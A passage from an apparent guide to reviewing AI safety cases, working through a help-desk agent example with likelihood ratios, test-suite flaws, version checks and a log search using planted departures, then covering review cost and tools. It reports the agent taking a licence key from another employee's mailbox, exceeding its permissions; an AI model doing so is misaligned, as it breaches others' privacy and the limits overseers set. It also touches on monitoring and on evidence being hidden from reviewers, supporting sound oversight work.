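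The first agent would get through 30,000 tests without a departure about 74% of the time, and the second about 5% of the time. If the tests are sound, a run with no departures favors the first agent by a likelihood ratio of about 15.

The auditors tried only 500 tasks. The first agent would complete all 500 without a departure 99.5% of the time and the second 95% of the time, a ratio of about 1.05. However skilled the auditors were, 500 tasks are far too few to reveal such a rare failure.

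The reviewer gives the certificate, the papers and the prize a likelihood ratio of 1 each, because the developer would probably have them whichever agent it had built. She can't yet give a ratio to the six months of use, because she doesn't know whether anyone would have noticed a departure.

### Step 3: merge items that share a weakness

The summary and the three reports describe the same 30,000 tasks, so she merges them into one item.

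The three suites also have a common origin. One team wrote all the tasks, and one grading program decided whether the agent had left its scope. If the program can't see some kinds of departure, all three suites would look clean. The reviewer puts the chance of such a flaw at 25%, whichever agent the developer has built. The chance of a clean result is then about 81% for the first agent and 29% for the second:

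0.25 + 0.75 × 0.74 ≈ 0.81

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.29

The ratio falls from 15 to about 2.8. If she began at even odds, the tests now raise the claim's probability to 74% instead of 94%.

### Step 4: check version, scope and date

The developer replaced the agent's model two months ago and gave the agent permission to install software. The reviewer finds that the third suite and the audit examined the earlier version. The certificate covers the developer's data centres, not the department that builds the agent. Only the last two months of use, about 20,000 tasks, involve the current version.

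That leaves 20,000 relevant test tasks. By the zero-failure rule, even if there were no failures in those tasks, the tests would only support a failure rate limit of about 1 in 6,700 at 95% confidence, so the developer's statement about its own tests is wrong. With the possible flaw included, the ratio is about 2.5 and the probability is 71%.

This step takes little time and needs no technical skill beyond reading dates and version numbers, so a reviewer with a large file could reasonably do it first.

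### Step 5: search for counter-evidence

The reviewer asks the developer for everything it left out, including failed or abandoned test runs, unpublished audits and customer complaints. She also searches the last two months of logs with a program that flags any action involving someone other than the employee who asked for help. To measure how well the search works, a colleague plants 20 invented departures in the logs. She finds 12, which suggests a detection rate of 60%.

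She also finds a real incident. An employee had asked for a program that needed a licence key, and the agent took the key from another employee's mailbox. The help desk had recorded this as a licensing problem, so it never appeared in the list of incidents.

One departure in 20,000 tasks is evidence against the claim that the agent meets the limit, though it may seem to confirm it. At a detection rate of 60%, the reviewer's search had about an 11% chance of finding exactly one departure by the first agent, which meets the limit, and about a 36% chance by the second, which doesn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.3. Combined with the tests, the finding lowers the probability that the claim is true to 42%.

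She then has to look at the tests again. If the grading program doesn't record which mailboxes the agent opens, none of the test tasks could have revealed this kind of departure. She would then give the tests a ratio of 1, which would lower the probability to about 23%.

### Step 6: state the remaining confidence and what would withdraw it

The file looks very different after the review:

| Item | What it supports now | Weight |
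|---|---|---|
| 20,000 test tasks on the current version | The agent seldom leaves its scope in ways that the grading program can detect. | Ratio of about 2.5, or less if the program can't see mailboxes |
| Search of two months of logs | The current version has left its scope at least once. | Ratio of about 0.3 |
| 10,000 test tasks, the audit and four months of use | The earlier version seldom left its scope in ways that anyone noticed. | Set aside |
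| Certificate, papers and prize | Other people approve of parts of the developer's work. | Set aside |

The reviewer reports that the evidence doesn't support the claim. Her 42% depends on her having started at even odds, so she also reports that the evidence as a whole counts slightly against the claim. A colleague who started at 80% would end at about 74% from the same evidence.

The logs support a weaker claim. With one departure found in 20,000 tasks and a detection rate of 60%, the 95% upper bound on the departure rate is 4.7 / (20,000 × 0.6), or about 1 in 2,500 tasks. But the detection rate was estimated from only twenty planted departures and could be as low as about 40%, which would raise the bound to about 1 in 1,700.

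If the company accepts the weaker claim of 1 in 2,500, it should write down in advance what would withdraw it:

- the developer changes the model, or anyone changes the agent's tools or permissions;
- the same search finds four or more further departures in the next 20,000 tasks;
- a new trial with planted departures gives a detection rate well below 60%;
- the agent leaves its scope in a way that does serious harm, however rarely.

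The company will probably want to block the agent's access to mailboxes at once. That is sensible, but it changes the agent's permissions, so the company needs new evidence about the changed version. Like the RobotCorp team, it could make a smaller decision for now, such as extending the trial for three months with better monitoring.

### Where reviewers will still disagree

The reviewer's 42% depends on her guess that there is a 25% chance the tests share a flaw. A guess of 5% would have given 58%, and a guess of 50% would have given 32%. The arithmetic doesn't establish which guess is right, but two reviewers can use it to find exactly where they disagree, and they can settle much of the dispute by examining the grading program.

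Reviewers should form their own views before they discuss the case, because a group can quickly settle on the first objection someone raises. Barrett and colleagues recommend this both when reviewers first read the case and when they weigh the evidence. The 2006 study of fallacies also suggests keeping each reviewer's list of problems, since the overlap between the lists gives a rough indication of how many problems everyone missed.

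A structured review can produce serious objections, as the DeepMind review did, but nobody has shown that it finds more than an experienced reader would find without one. The DeepMind reviewers noticed many of the problems they eventually raised during their first reading, and the more experienced members noticed more of them. Several good points from that reading never made it into the structured analysis, including that DeepMind had tested whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to. Robin Bloomfield, who helped invent the method, was one of the reviewers, and no second team reviewed the same case without it.

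### What a review costs

The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round, with almost no contact with the developer. The RobotCorp team worked for 12 weeks and did not get to estimating the remaining risk. If a developer releases a new model every few months, a review this slow may be out of date by the time it ends.

Some of the delay is avoidable. The DeepMind reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing information they thought the developer should have supplied, such as a description of the system and the ways it could cause harm. They wrote that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for what was missing. A company can save more time by starting with the quickest checks. In the help desk example, the dates and version numbers alone showed that the developer had too few relevant tests.

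Software can help reviewers find misleading assurances. Yuan and colleagues propose translating safety arguments into formal logic so that a program can recognise suspicious patterns. The program could flag any argument that a system is safe because its parts are, unless the argument includes a statement about how the parts interact. It could also flag cases where a developer argues from an earlier system without discussing the differences. But the program would check only that these statements are present, so a developer could satisfy it with false ones. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using language models to find defeaters. Their suggestions could help a tired reviewer who has overlooked some, as long as a person decides which ones matter and nobody takes a short list as proof that few defeaters exist.

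A determined developer could still defeat the six steps. If it had deleted the log entry about the mailbox, the reviewer would have found no departure and become more confident in the claim. She can reduce this risk by taking the logs directly from the company's systems, where the developer can't edit them.
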